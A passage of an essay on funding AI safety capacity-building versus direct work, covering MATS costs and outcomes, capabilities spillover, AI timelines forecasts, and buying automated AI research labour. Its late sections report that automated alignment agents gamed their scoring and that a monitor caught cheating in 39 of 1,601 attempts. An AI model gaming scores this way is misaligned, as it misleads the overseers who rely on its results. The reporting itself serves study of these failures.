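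The figures also leave out the recruits' pay. At $150,000 a year, the salary is much larger than the training cost in the third column. Adding it gives a total of $214,000 per researcher-year in the top row and $163,000 in the bottom row, a difference of less than a third. A funder who is willing to pay that salary but can't find enough good people to hire should therefore be willing to pay for training even if only one recruit in ten is additional.

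Several other adjustments raise the cost. The 80% figure describes past trainees, and the next ones a programme admits may do less well. MATS's stipend and computing budget have also grown, from a combined $27,000 per trainee for summer 2026 ($15,000 and $12,000 respectively) to $43,200 for January 2027. If its other costs per trainee stayed the same, the total would now be about $57,000, raising every cost in the table by 40%.

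The cost estimate also omits mentors' time, because they are volunteers. Suppose a mentor spends one day a week on each trainee for twelve weeks, about 5% of a working year, and a year of the mentor's work is worth five years of a new researcher's. The programme then uses the equivalent of about a quarter of a new researcher's year per trainee. This makes little difference if the counterfactual share is 50%, but at 10% it removes two-fifths of the gain and raises the cost to about $107,000.

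Kidd says that MATS aims mainly to get people into AI safety careers faster, and that it doesn't expect all of them to be people who would otherwise never have joined. Faster entry can be worthwhile even if it adds no one to the field. If every trainee who enters the field would have done so anyway six months later, each trainee adds an average of 0.4 researcher-years, at a cost of $102,000 per researcher-year. Someone who expects only a few important years of safety research may value those six months more than a similar amount of work in the 2030s.

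Founders could change the result more than any of this. If one trainee in a hundred starts an organisation that would not otherwise exist, and it creates 20 jobs filled by people from outside the field, that adds 1.6 researcher-years per trainee, as much as the table's middle row. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. He also credits the grant that funded his earlier research, the people who urged him to try, and Apollo's first donors.

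## Can capacity-building make the risks from AI worse?

The cost estimates for training programmes assign zero value to a trainee who never works on AI safety. Some critics think the value can be negative. A course that teaches people to train and test AI models for safety research also prepares them for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. If AI becomes more powerful sooner, safety researchers have less time to get ready for it.

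### How many trainees go into capabilities work?

Only one of the 72 alumni (1.4%) in the 2024 survey by MATS was working on capabilities. MATS first published a figure of 7%, based on five people, but then removed two who had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered and two who had replied too late. Putting those two late replies back would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS objects that this would still leave out other alumni who replied late.

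Ryan Kidd has since said that, in MATS's longer-term data, eight alumni have safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If that ratio holds for the 80% of alumni whom MATS counts as working on AI safety, about 10% work on capabilities, seven times the survey's figure. That would be about ten people in a cohort of 98, the size of the summer 2025 cohort. In 2023, when cohorts were smaller, MATS thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five such people.

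Christopher Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* He found that around 80% were still in AI safety and estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. He produced both figures quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement. Some of the 4.5% may do work that has little to do with capabilities, and the figure leaves out capabilities researchers at smaller companies.

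None of these figures shows how many people a programme moved into capabilities work. In 2023 the typical MATS trainee was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and MATS believed most would have worked in AI anyway. But at least one respondent to the 2024 survey said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better.

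MATS tries to put off people who mainly want a career in AI. It has advertised mostly in AI safety circles, and its application includes difficult questions about AI safety. It also pays less than technology company internships. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd defends the lower pay as a way to select people who care about the problem. The stipend fell from $50 an hour to $40, and then to $30 for winter 2023–24. The January 2027 stipend of $19,200 is back to about $40 an hour over twelve 40-hour weeks. Low pay is a crude filter because it also deters people with children or debts who may care just as much.

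### How many capabilities researchers can one safety researcher offset?

A programme can send some people into capabilities and still reduce the risk. One of Bergal's readers illustrated this with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 new people into each field, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. In this example, any programme that produces more than one safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers lowers the ratio.

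To see why the ratio might matter, suppose dangerous AI is 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work away. Without the programme, it arrives in ten years, and safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work first. With the programme, it arrives about six months sooner, but the larger safety field does about 14,300 researcher-years of work first.

In 2023 MATS guessed that one more trainee working on safety would offset five to ten more capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly mattered, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. Kidd now thinks that one typical safety researcher probably offsets about 100 capabilities researchers, though he doesn't think ten is crazy. These are personal judgements, but if any of them is right, a programme with eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities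 does far more good than harm.

The calculation depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Another reader objected that some alignment work makes today's models more reliable, and so more useful, without helping to control much more powerful ones. People who do this work may belong on the capabilities side of the ratio. The next table shows the example's results if only some of the 500 safety trainees do work that will help with dangerous AI, and the others speed AI up as much as an ordinary capabilities researcher does.

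| Safety trainees whose work helps | Years until dangerous AI | Years of helpful safety work by then |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| All 500 | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| 250 | 9.3 | 11,600 |
| 91 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 9,600 |

The programme does harm if fewer than about 91 of the 500 do helpful work. With MATS's 8 to 1 split, only about one in ten of the safety alumni would need to do helpful work to avoid this. The table also assumes that all 1,000 existing safety researchers do helpful work. If they are no more likely than the trainees to do helpful work, the programme improves the ratio whatever that likelihood is.

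A bigger problem is that one piece of safety research can speed up AI far more than an ordinary researcher does. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want, but it also made them much more useful, and ChatGPT's success brought money and people into the industry. If all 500 safety trainees in the example did helpful work, but one of them found a method that sped up AI as much as 4,500 extra researchers would, that method would cancel the programme's whole benefit.

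In a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He was undecided whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily. Others already had the idea, he said, so somebody would soon have developed it anyway. He also thought a delay of a year or two would have gained little, because the safety field was tiny and much of its later research needed more capable models. For example, researchers couldn't study how well two AI models debate each other until the models could debate.

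This is a reasonable defence of RLHF, though it comes from someone whose programme trains people to do similar research. It also measures the delay only by the safety research people would have done. A delay would have given governments another year or two to write laws, and some research has to happen in stages, however many people work on it.

If spillovers like this are the main danger, a programme's choice of research topics matters more than the few alumni who take capabilities jobs. Kidd says that much of the best interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, uses models well behind the most advanced ones. Other topics, such as how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, depend more on new and more capable models. A mentor could also ask whether an AI company would pay for each project anyway. Avoiding such projects would probably rule out some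 useful work, but it would also direct trainees towards problems that companies neglect.

### Did worry about AI risk create the leading AI companies?

One critic argues that earlier capacity-building led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic isn't sure capacity-building should be blamed for them, but thinks that if it should, it has probably done much more harm than good so far.

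Concern about safety can lead people to start another competing AI company, as it did with Anthropic. According to the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, one reason for starting Anthropic was that safety researchers need the most advanced models to work on, and even people who were very worried about AI accepted this reason.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that anyone who assigns blame this broadly has to assign credit just as broadly. The same movement has a public record of worrying about AI for a long time, for altruistic reasons, and is one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about it. He thought this might be worth more than the harm from speeding up AI. But he found it quite plausible that capacity-building had been strongly negative overall, so he objected more to the critic's accounting than to the conclusion.

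Bergal is more confident that the movement has done good, even after accounting for what Sam Bankman-Fried did. She doubts that the world would have gained much useful time without the movement, and thinks it would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them and less time to prepare usefully.

Nobody can check either story, because both depend on when other founders would have built similar companies. Counting credit broadly also has some odd results. For instance, most of the new money that AI safety groups hope for comes from Anthropic, so the movement would get credit for funds that exist only because the company succeeded.

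Bergal's argument about the future is stronger. She expects capacity-building to speed up AI far less than it may have done in the past, because so much money and so many people are now going into AI for other reasons. Ten extra researchers would add 10% to a field of 100 but only 0.1% to a field of 10,000. The argument is less reassuring about founders, since one person who starts a successful AI company can attract thousands of others to the field.

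If the critic is right about the past, programmes should be wary of encouraging anyone to build a safer competitor, but that wouldn't show that training an auditor or a policy adviser today does harm. Kidd sees some merit in building a safer competitor, because a company whose models are safer and nearly as good leaves its rivals without an excuse for being less safe, and governments can then require the same of everyone. But he also calls the present race very reckless and thinks governments will have to slow it down.

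### Where do a programme's incentives lead?

Habryka thinks some capacity-building is predictably extremely good and some predictably extremely bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. His best short test is to look at the positions people end up in. He is suspicious of programmes that mostly send people into positions that give them reasons to build more powerful AI or to become more powerful themselves. He favours programmes that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

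An AI company's safety team does badly on this test. Its members may care about safety as much as anyone, but they often own shares in the company, and their managers want to release new models. Most of the 36 people who stayed on after MATS's winter 2023–24 programme were aiming for jobs at leading AI companies, although MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to get such a job and succeeded. Many would probably accept a different job, since 87% of alumni told MATS they were interested in working at a government AI safety institute, according to Kidd.

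Bankman-Fried is an example of the other danger, becoming personally more powerful. He set out to make a fortune for good causes, and FTX's collapse damaged the reputation of the movement that had encouraged him.

Habryka offers the test only as a rough guide, and applying it strictly would be a mistake, because somebody has to build safety measures into companies' products and outsiders can't easily do that. A programme director who accepts the test doesn't have to train fewer people. They could recruit more mentors from governments, universities and auditors, and publish how many alumni work at each AI company and in what role. MATS's own list of employers combines companies, nonprofits and government bodies in a single total of more than 200 people.

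### Does fast growth lower a field's standards?

A field that grows quickly has more newcomers for each experienced person. In 2023 MATS listed common criticisms of programmes like its own, including that they might flood the field with naive views or with people who simply repeat what their mentors think.

MATS responded by making trainees defend their own reasoning. A month into the programme, each had to write a plan naming the danger they were working on and explaining how their project would reduce it. MATS also housed people from different research groups together so that they would argue, and several trainees changed mentors when their interests changed. These measures are sensible, but they aren't evidence that trainees came to think more independently. The Lightcone critic who says many recent trainees can't explain the basic danger evidently thinks the measures haven't worked.

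John Wentworth, a researcher who has mentored at MATS, suspects that its focus on more accessible research attracts weaker people than PIBBSS, a smaller programme, does. He judged this mainly by how clever people seemed in conversation. Kidd disagreed, noting that many MATS applicants get full marks on its coding and aptitude tests. Neither piece of evidence is much use, since impressions vary and a test can't rank the many applicants who get full marks.

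How much dilution is worth accepting depends on how many people the field needs. Kidd once tried to estimate that number by assuming that making advanced AI safe would take as much labour as the Apollo programme, or 810,000 person-years. If AI tools made each researcher thirty times as productive and there were three years to finish, the field would need 9,000 researchers. Buck Shlegeris thought the calculation too strange to be informative, partly because its assumptions came from predictions that were inconsistent with one another. Garrett Baker objected that it left out research that has to happen in sequence. If such research limits the field's progress, he argued, the field should give up some growth to attract better researchers.

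Careless outreach can also do harm without adding anyone to the field. Bergal mentions programmes that misrepresent the main ideas to a large audience, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. One MATS alumnus said the programme had made them feel they didn't belong in AI safety and had slowed their involvement. A larger programme with the same faults would put off more people. This is a reason to fix a programme before expanding it, and a programme that can't find enough good mentors should stay small.

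### What do recruits leave behind?

Recruiting can also do harm if the work people leave was more valuable than the work they take up. The reader who raised this with Bergal had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI, whatever their skills or interests.

Others replied that AI safety needs managers, recruiters and communicators as well as researchers, and that many able people stay away because they underrate themselves. One of them knew two public health doctors who now do exceptional work on AI risk. But people who changed careers and achieved less than before are harder to notice.

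Suppose ten public-health workers each take a year off to retrain. Three get jobs in AI safety, where they do twice as much good as before, and seven return to their old jobs. The retraining programme can report three successes, but the ten have together lost ten years of public-health work, and the three need more than three years in their new jobs to make up for it. The loss would be much smaller if all ten had first tried a weekend course.

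Honest advice after a rejection would help too. Kairos, which runs SPAR, has tried to word its decision emails so that applicants better suited to other work consider other options and promising ones don't read too much into one rejection.

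## How do short AI timelines change the answer?

The field of 1,000 people in the first section needed about three years to recover the direct work it gave up in order to recruit. If the deadline comes sooner, such a field would do better to recruit nobody.

When Toby Ord advised building capacity first in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Forecasts made in 2026 range from about one year to more than twenty, partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they are predicting different events.

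### How much time do forecasters expect?

The shortest of these forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. This milestone is close to the deadline in the switching formula, because human research might add little after it.

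The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group.

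The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their forecast shortened by a year in three months, so it could presumably lengthen just as quickly.

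In the group's August edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Brendan Halstead gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He therefore saw a one-in-five chance of waiting more than eight years for a weaker system than the one the group now expects in 2027.

Other people who follow AI closely are less sure about 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the short forecasts rely on benchmark tasks that a computer can grade, which are tidier than real work. At OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much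 more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. But METR's estimate is about Anthropic, where Naam had little data, so both could be right.

The middle forecasts fall in the early 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the July 2026 estimate for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To count, a system must handle a robotic assembly task as well as written and programming tests. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the field found a median date of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Several respondents noted that including physical jobs made their dates later.

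The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecasts much longer timelines. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its estimate.

### Which wins under each forecast?

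Counting from late November 2026, these forecasts leave about one, six and 23 years. The next table applies the switching formula from the growth models to these periods, again with 3% attrition. A professional who already has most of the skills might need only six months of training, while the earlier guess for a research lead was at least three years. Capacity-building is worthwhile only if the time left exceeds the break-even time.

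| Return | Training | Break-even time | 1 year left | 6 years left | 23 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | 12.4 years | Direct work | Direct work | Building |
| 10% | 3 years | 14.9 years | Direct work | Direct work | Building |
| 20% | 6 months | 5.9 years | Direct work | About equal | Building |
| 20% | 3 years | 8.4 years | Direct work | Direct work | Building |
| 50% | 6 months | 2.6 years | Direct work | Building | Building |
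| 50% | 3 years | 5.1 years | Direct work | Building | Building |
| 100% | 6 months | 1.5 years | Direct work | Building | Building |
| 100% | 3 years | 4.0 years | Direct work | Building | Building |

With one year left, direct work is the better choice in every row. Even the return of 2.9 assumed earlier for BlueDot would justify only about two more months of recruiting, and only if the recruits were as productive as BlueDot's staff would have been. Capacity-building is better in every row with 23 years left. At these returns, disagreement about how well recruitment works affects the choice only under something like the middle forecast.

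Nobody knows which forecast is right, so it is better to combine them. Suppose someone puts a 60% chance on the deadline being one year away, 30% on six years and 10% on 23 years. A recruit who needs six months of training can then expect to do about 3.5 years of work before the deadline arrives or they leave the field. For one more person deciding what to do next year, recruiting beats direct work if the return is above 29%.

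Nearly half of those 3.5 years come from the 10% chance that AI takes 23 years. If that 10% moves to the one-year forecast, the required return rises to 54%. So someone who expects advanced AI next year can still have a good reason to recruit, provided they aren't too confident in that forecast.

### Which programmes stop being worthwhile first?

As AI timelines shorten, the programmes that take longest to produce a worker are the first to stop being worthwhile. A 16-year-old with two years of school left and a four-year degree to follow can't start full-time work for six years. At a return of 50%, recruiting such pupils is worthwhile only if more than eight years remain, and at 100%, only if more than seven do.

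Persuading someone to start a five-year doctorate is almost as slow if the aim is the work they do after graduating. But doctoral students can do useful research while they learn, so a doctorate on a current safety problem delays their contribution much less than one in an unrelated subject.

Experienced people can help soonest. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal asks for programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area, and for workshops that introduce AI risk to policymakers, journalists and academics. A journalist who attends a workshop could write a better article the next week. One respondent to the February survey thought recruiting experienced people, who could lead organisations and bring in their own contacts, mattered much more than recruiting juniors.

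Bergal also wants retreats where promising students meet professionals, and she calls university groups and workshops for young people extremely neglected relative to their past impact. That impact comes mostly from years when students had more time to develop. With one year left, students in their final term might still be worth recruiting, but first-year students who plan to finish their degrees would probably graduate too late.

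### Can newcomers catch up with AI?

One reader of Bergal's essay thought short timelines already justified giving less priority to the early stages of recruitment. The reader expected AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who started serious work on AI safety over the following year would be below "intelligence escape velocity", meaning that their research ability would always lag behind the best AI systems.

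The switching formula can account for this worry. If newcomers' research stops being useful a year before that of experienced researchers, the effect is the same as adding a year of training. If half of the newcomers never become useful, the return halves. With six months of training, halving the return from 50% to 25% raises the break-even time from 2.6 years to 4.8. Recruiting would still be the better choice with six years left, but not for someone who expects the deadline in 2028.

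Bergal accepted that short timelines count somewhat against work with high-school students. But she said that other people, including some university students, often become useful within a year of getting involved. She therefore thought most capacity-building still looked very good on very short timelines.

Another commenter argued that AI models help newcomers fill gaps in their knowledge, and that very little of the value of people in AI safety comes from their research anyway. The commenter thought most of their value comes from helping others understand the danger and what might reduce it, and that building tools to help companies or countries coordinate also matters.

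The pessimistic reader conceded that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. But mentors gain little from working with someone who can't contribute to research, so a weak researcher may get fewer chances to advance. The reader also thought that a newcomer who managed AI agents without understanding AI safety could soon lose that job to another agent.

Neither side has much evidence. The figure of one half is a guess, though a preliminary result that the AI Futures Project reported in August gives it some support. Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste in tests by P-Zero Research. It would matter a great deal if AI systems already had the judgement that research leads take years to learn. But the tests used tasks with verifiable answers. A research lead often has to choose between projects whose value nobody can check for years, and Naam's objection to tidy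 benchmarks also applies here.

Bergal's essay describes some careers that progressed quickly. Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning bootcamp at Redwood before helping to teach it, and the job led to an internship. Marius Hobbhahn began safety research on the side in 2022, took part in MATS in early 2023, and then started Apollo.

How fast these careers look depends on when one starts counting. Nadeau had already learned practical machine learning at university and had expected human-level AI since high school. Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, in 2015, then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare. A programme could have results within a year if it found people at that stage, but not if it had to start with beginners.

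The earlier MATS figures for people who stayed on after the winter of 2023–24 cover more careers. Most of these people were working full-time on AI safety within five months, which supports Bergal's claim about speed. However, MATS had selected them carefully, and a full-time job doesn't prove that their work was useful.

Opinion in the field gives some support to the claim that most of the value lies outside research. In the February survey of which areas most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy came near the top, while technical safety research came tenth out of 14. The respondents had all attended the same event, and a critic said its organisers had favoured people who shared their outlook. Policy work is also not a quick way for most beginners to contribute, because they lack a senior adviser's contacts and judgement.

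If AI does match top experts in 2028, the pessimist therefore seems right to worry about beginners whose only plan is to become researchers. But AI that good would soon replace experienced safety researchers too. The worry is a better reason to choose research projects and recruits that can help soon than to prefer research over recruitment in general.

### Is work worth more if AI arrives soon?

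The combined calculation treated a year of work as equally valuable whenever advanced AI arrives. Some people think work matters more if AI comes soon, because governments and other donors will have had less time to respond. The safety community also has close ties to today's leading AI companies, which makes them more likely to adopt its ideas. The community would probably lose influence if governments took over the main projects or Chinese companies moved ahead.

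This assumption has a large effect. If a year of work is worth twice as much under the one-year forecast as under the others, the required return on recruiting rises from 29% to 43%. If it is worth five times as much, the required return is 73%.

The main argument for betting on longer timelines is that people can do more with the extra time. Effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a field would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, with more experienced mentors and a better idea of what to work on. But each person matters less in a larger field, and governments would have had eight more years to act without its help.

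A rough research note on whether short timelines are really higher-leverage also covers how well the future would go if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Its two authors separately estimated this for scenarios where AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. One thought the future would be worth 29% more with automation in 2035 than in 2027, and the other 54% more. Both rated 2045 well below 2035. They thought a small group was more likely to seize power if AI came early, and that authoritarian governments would have more influence if it came late.

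On these figures, people trying to prevent a takeover should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk by about 30% to 50% more there. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can act at once plausibly meet this condition. The note suggests that donors plan for dates closer to 2035, because money is easier to use well when organisations have time to grow. One author calls several of the inputs "illegible guesses", so the percentages deserve little trust. The distinction between people who can act now and resources that need time is more convincing, and most recruiters are in a position closer to the donors'.

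People also disagree about which scenario is more neglected. If AI arrived in 2027, others would have less time to join the work. But one commenter on Ord's essay thinks people with short timelines already dominate discussion more than their arguments deserve. If most of the field is preparing for 2027, someone who prepares for 2035 may find more important work that nobody has started.

According to thezvi, a plan is bad if it would take too long should AI arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback should AI arrive later. One person may find it hard to plan for both cases, but a field can divide its people between them. A donor has proposed that if AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, half the money should be allocated as if there were five years and half as if there were ten. Applying this rule to labour, with the probabilities above, a return of 50% and six months of training,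 would put 60% of people into direct work and 40% into capacity-building.

This hedge won't maximise the expected amount of work. At a return of 50%, the combined calculation favours having each additional person recruit. But the return would fall as more people recruited, and a field that only recruited would have produced no research in the most likely scenario.

### Was "build first" good advice in 2014?

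In 2026, twelve years after Ord's essay appeared, the EA Forum's curator drew attention to it again and added a poll. The curator asked whether the movement had used its resources well in that decade, or should have put more into gaining funding, power, general expertise, and a larger, more cohesive community.

Most comments from poll respondents favoured more capacity-building. One respondent thought the movement had been a marked success but still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times drained energy from projects that were helping it grow. Another wanted more investment in the kind of growth pursued by the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. The commenter who objected to the dominance of short timelines said that this objection largely determined their answer.

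Under the switching formula, the best time to move from capacity-building to direct work depends heavily on timelines. If the deadline is the end of 2027, a field with a 20% return and six months of training should have switched in early 2022, so Ord's decade of building, which ran until 2024, lasted about two years too long. With a 50% return, the best date would have been mid-2025, and his advice would have been about right. If the deadline is instead October 2032, a field with a 20% return should be switching about now.

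The movement never followed Ord's plan closely enough to test it, since by Todd's 2015 estimate less than 5% of its resources went to meta work.

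## Can saved money buy AI labour later?

AI labour weakens the original contrast between money and people. A donor who can buy research as computing time doesn't have to find, persuade or train anybody, so saved money can also buy research hours later.

In the earlier comparison, a researcher who invested $150,000 for ten years ended up with about $232,000, which bought only 1.1 researcher-years. Anthropic recently ran AI researchers for about $4 an hour each. At that price, $232,000 would buy 58,000 hours, or 29 working years of 2,000 hours. This would help only if the AI did useful research and someone could recognise it as useful.

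### Could AI labour absorb the money?

Zach Stein-Perlman thinks donors probably have about thirty times more money than AI safety organisations can spend. He knows of only two uses that might absorb almost unlimited sums. One is buying AI inference (computing time for running trained models) to do safety work during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems would do most AI research and progress would be very fast. The other is buying control of distant galaxies afterwards, if property rights survive. He thinks buying galaxies is a worse use of money than today's safety grants.

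He is also very unsure about buying inference. Even if it turns out to be important, he says, donors may not be able to spend $10 billion or more on it effectively. He advises them to give faster now, because much more money is coming and each extra dollar will do less once it arrives.

He estimates that spending $1 billion a year for eight years has a present cost of about $2 billion, assuming investment returns of nearly 50% a year. At 5%, the cost would be $6.5 billion, which is still a small part of the money available, even at the lower estimate of $40 billion. His advice therefore doesn't depend on the high return.

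*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that short timelines call for spending $1 billion to $50 billion a year over the next two or three years, and that automated labour is the obvious way to spend so much so quickly. For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* guesses that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion.

### What can AI researchers do now?

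The best results so far come from problems where a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how, in April 2026, the company gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum, a place to run code and a server that scored their ideas. Their task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports a score of 97%, well above that of human researchers. It also reports that the agents found ways to get a good score without doing the task properly.

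A larger experiment followed in August, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

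The leading method for each fault also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the team selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, the team had collected ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

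The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The deception figures in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* have the same problem. The agents' final methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect safety score, against an average of 20% for methods from six researchers. The comparison shows that cheap, repeated search can beat a good first guess, but not that the agents are better researchers. The study also tests Anthropic's own model, and its team includes Anthropic staff, although the team has published its code.

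Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a harder test. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of inference and access to GPUs per question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data that doesn't match its assumptions. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

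They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed computing problems and run hundreds of experiments without engineering help. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both runs ended with more than half of the inference budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

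Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approaches. But repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews so that others could judge for themselves.

The same model therefore did well when people had already defined success and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. This difference matters more to a donor than the average ability of AI researchers, because many of the hardest safety problems don't come with a definition of success.

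In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own metrics, as Fortune (2026) notes. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

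More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, so donors who plan around these weaknesses may find some of them gone within two years.

### What would still be scarce?

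Someone has to choose the problems for agents to work on, because a fault that nobody has noticed yet has no benchmark. In the August experiment, people selected the ten faults and tested the benchmarks before the agents started. Giving an agent a human researcher's idea at the start made no difference in 30 runs, which suggests that agents need little help with methods once they have a good benchmark to aim at. But when the team used only one benchmark, the improvements did not carry over to other tests.

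Money is not the main limit on this kind of work. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding GPUs. At that price, $10 billion would pay for about ten million such searches, far more than existing problems and benchmarks could support. Harder faults would cost more to find, because some may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days.

Checking the results is also difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents were trying to help. A company might then train a more powerful model in the false belief that it was safe, which could be worse than knowing the research had failed.

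AI reviewers can do some of the checking. In the two case studies, the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft, and they found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But both papers were poor, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. In the August experiment, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most were resubmissions of the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

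Donors may also be unable to buy access to the strongest models. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving in 2024 and now works at METR, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that she expected the leading companies to be close together when AI first automated much of AI research. She thought competition would then push them to sell access. If one company later moved well ahead, it might keep its best model to itself.

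An AI company might also charge a very high price, because it could have used any computing time it sold to build a better model. OpenAI's report gives a small example of how readily computing time can be moved to another use. In August, new security rules cut the computing time for training experiments with OpenAI's Astra models by 59% in a week. Work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall.

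Cotra suggests that donors hold shares in companies such as Nvidia, which would probably rise with the price of computing. This protects them only partly. If $1 billion in shares triples in value while the price of an hour of AI labour rises from $4 to $40, the donors can buy 75 million hours instead of 250 million. Donors could instead buy GPUs, rent them out until they need AI labour, and then run AI researchers on them, but they would still need an AI company's permission to use its latest model. Much of the money promised to AI safety is already in Anthropic shares, so the donors who hold them have some protection against rising prices.

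More agents won't always produce an answer sooner, either, because of the serial depth that Ord described. A hundred agents can search together for the next idea in a proof, but they can't skip a step. Negotiations between governments may also have to wait for people to meet, even if an AI drafts the treaty quickly.

### How much AI work can one person check?

Suppose an organisation has ten people who can judge research, each with 1,000 hours a year for checking. If one hour of checking is enough for 20 hours of AI work, they can use 200,000 AI hours a year, which would cost $800,000 at $4 an hour.

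Another $1 million donated for inference would then buy only work that nobody has time to check. One more qualified person would let the organisation use another 20,000 AI hours. By the marginal test, the organisation is labour-constrained again, even though it can buy as much AI labour as it wants.

The table applies the same reasoning to $10 billion spent in one year. Its figures are based on the assumption that each checker does 1,000 hours of checking at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's team paid its human researchers.

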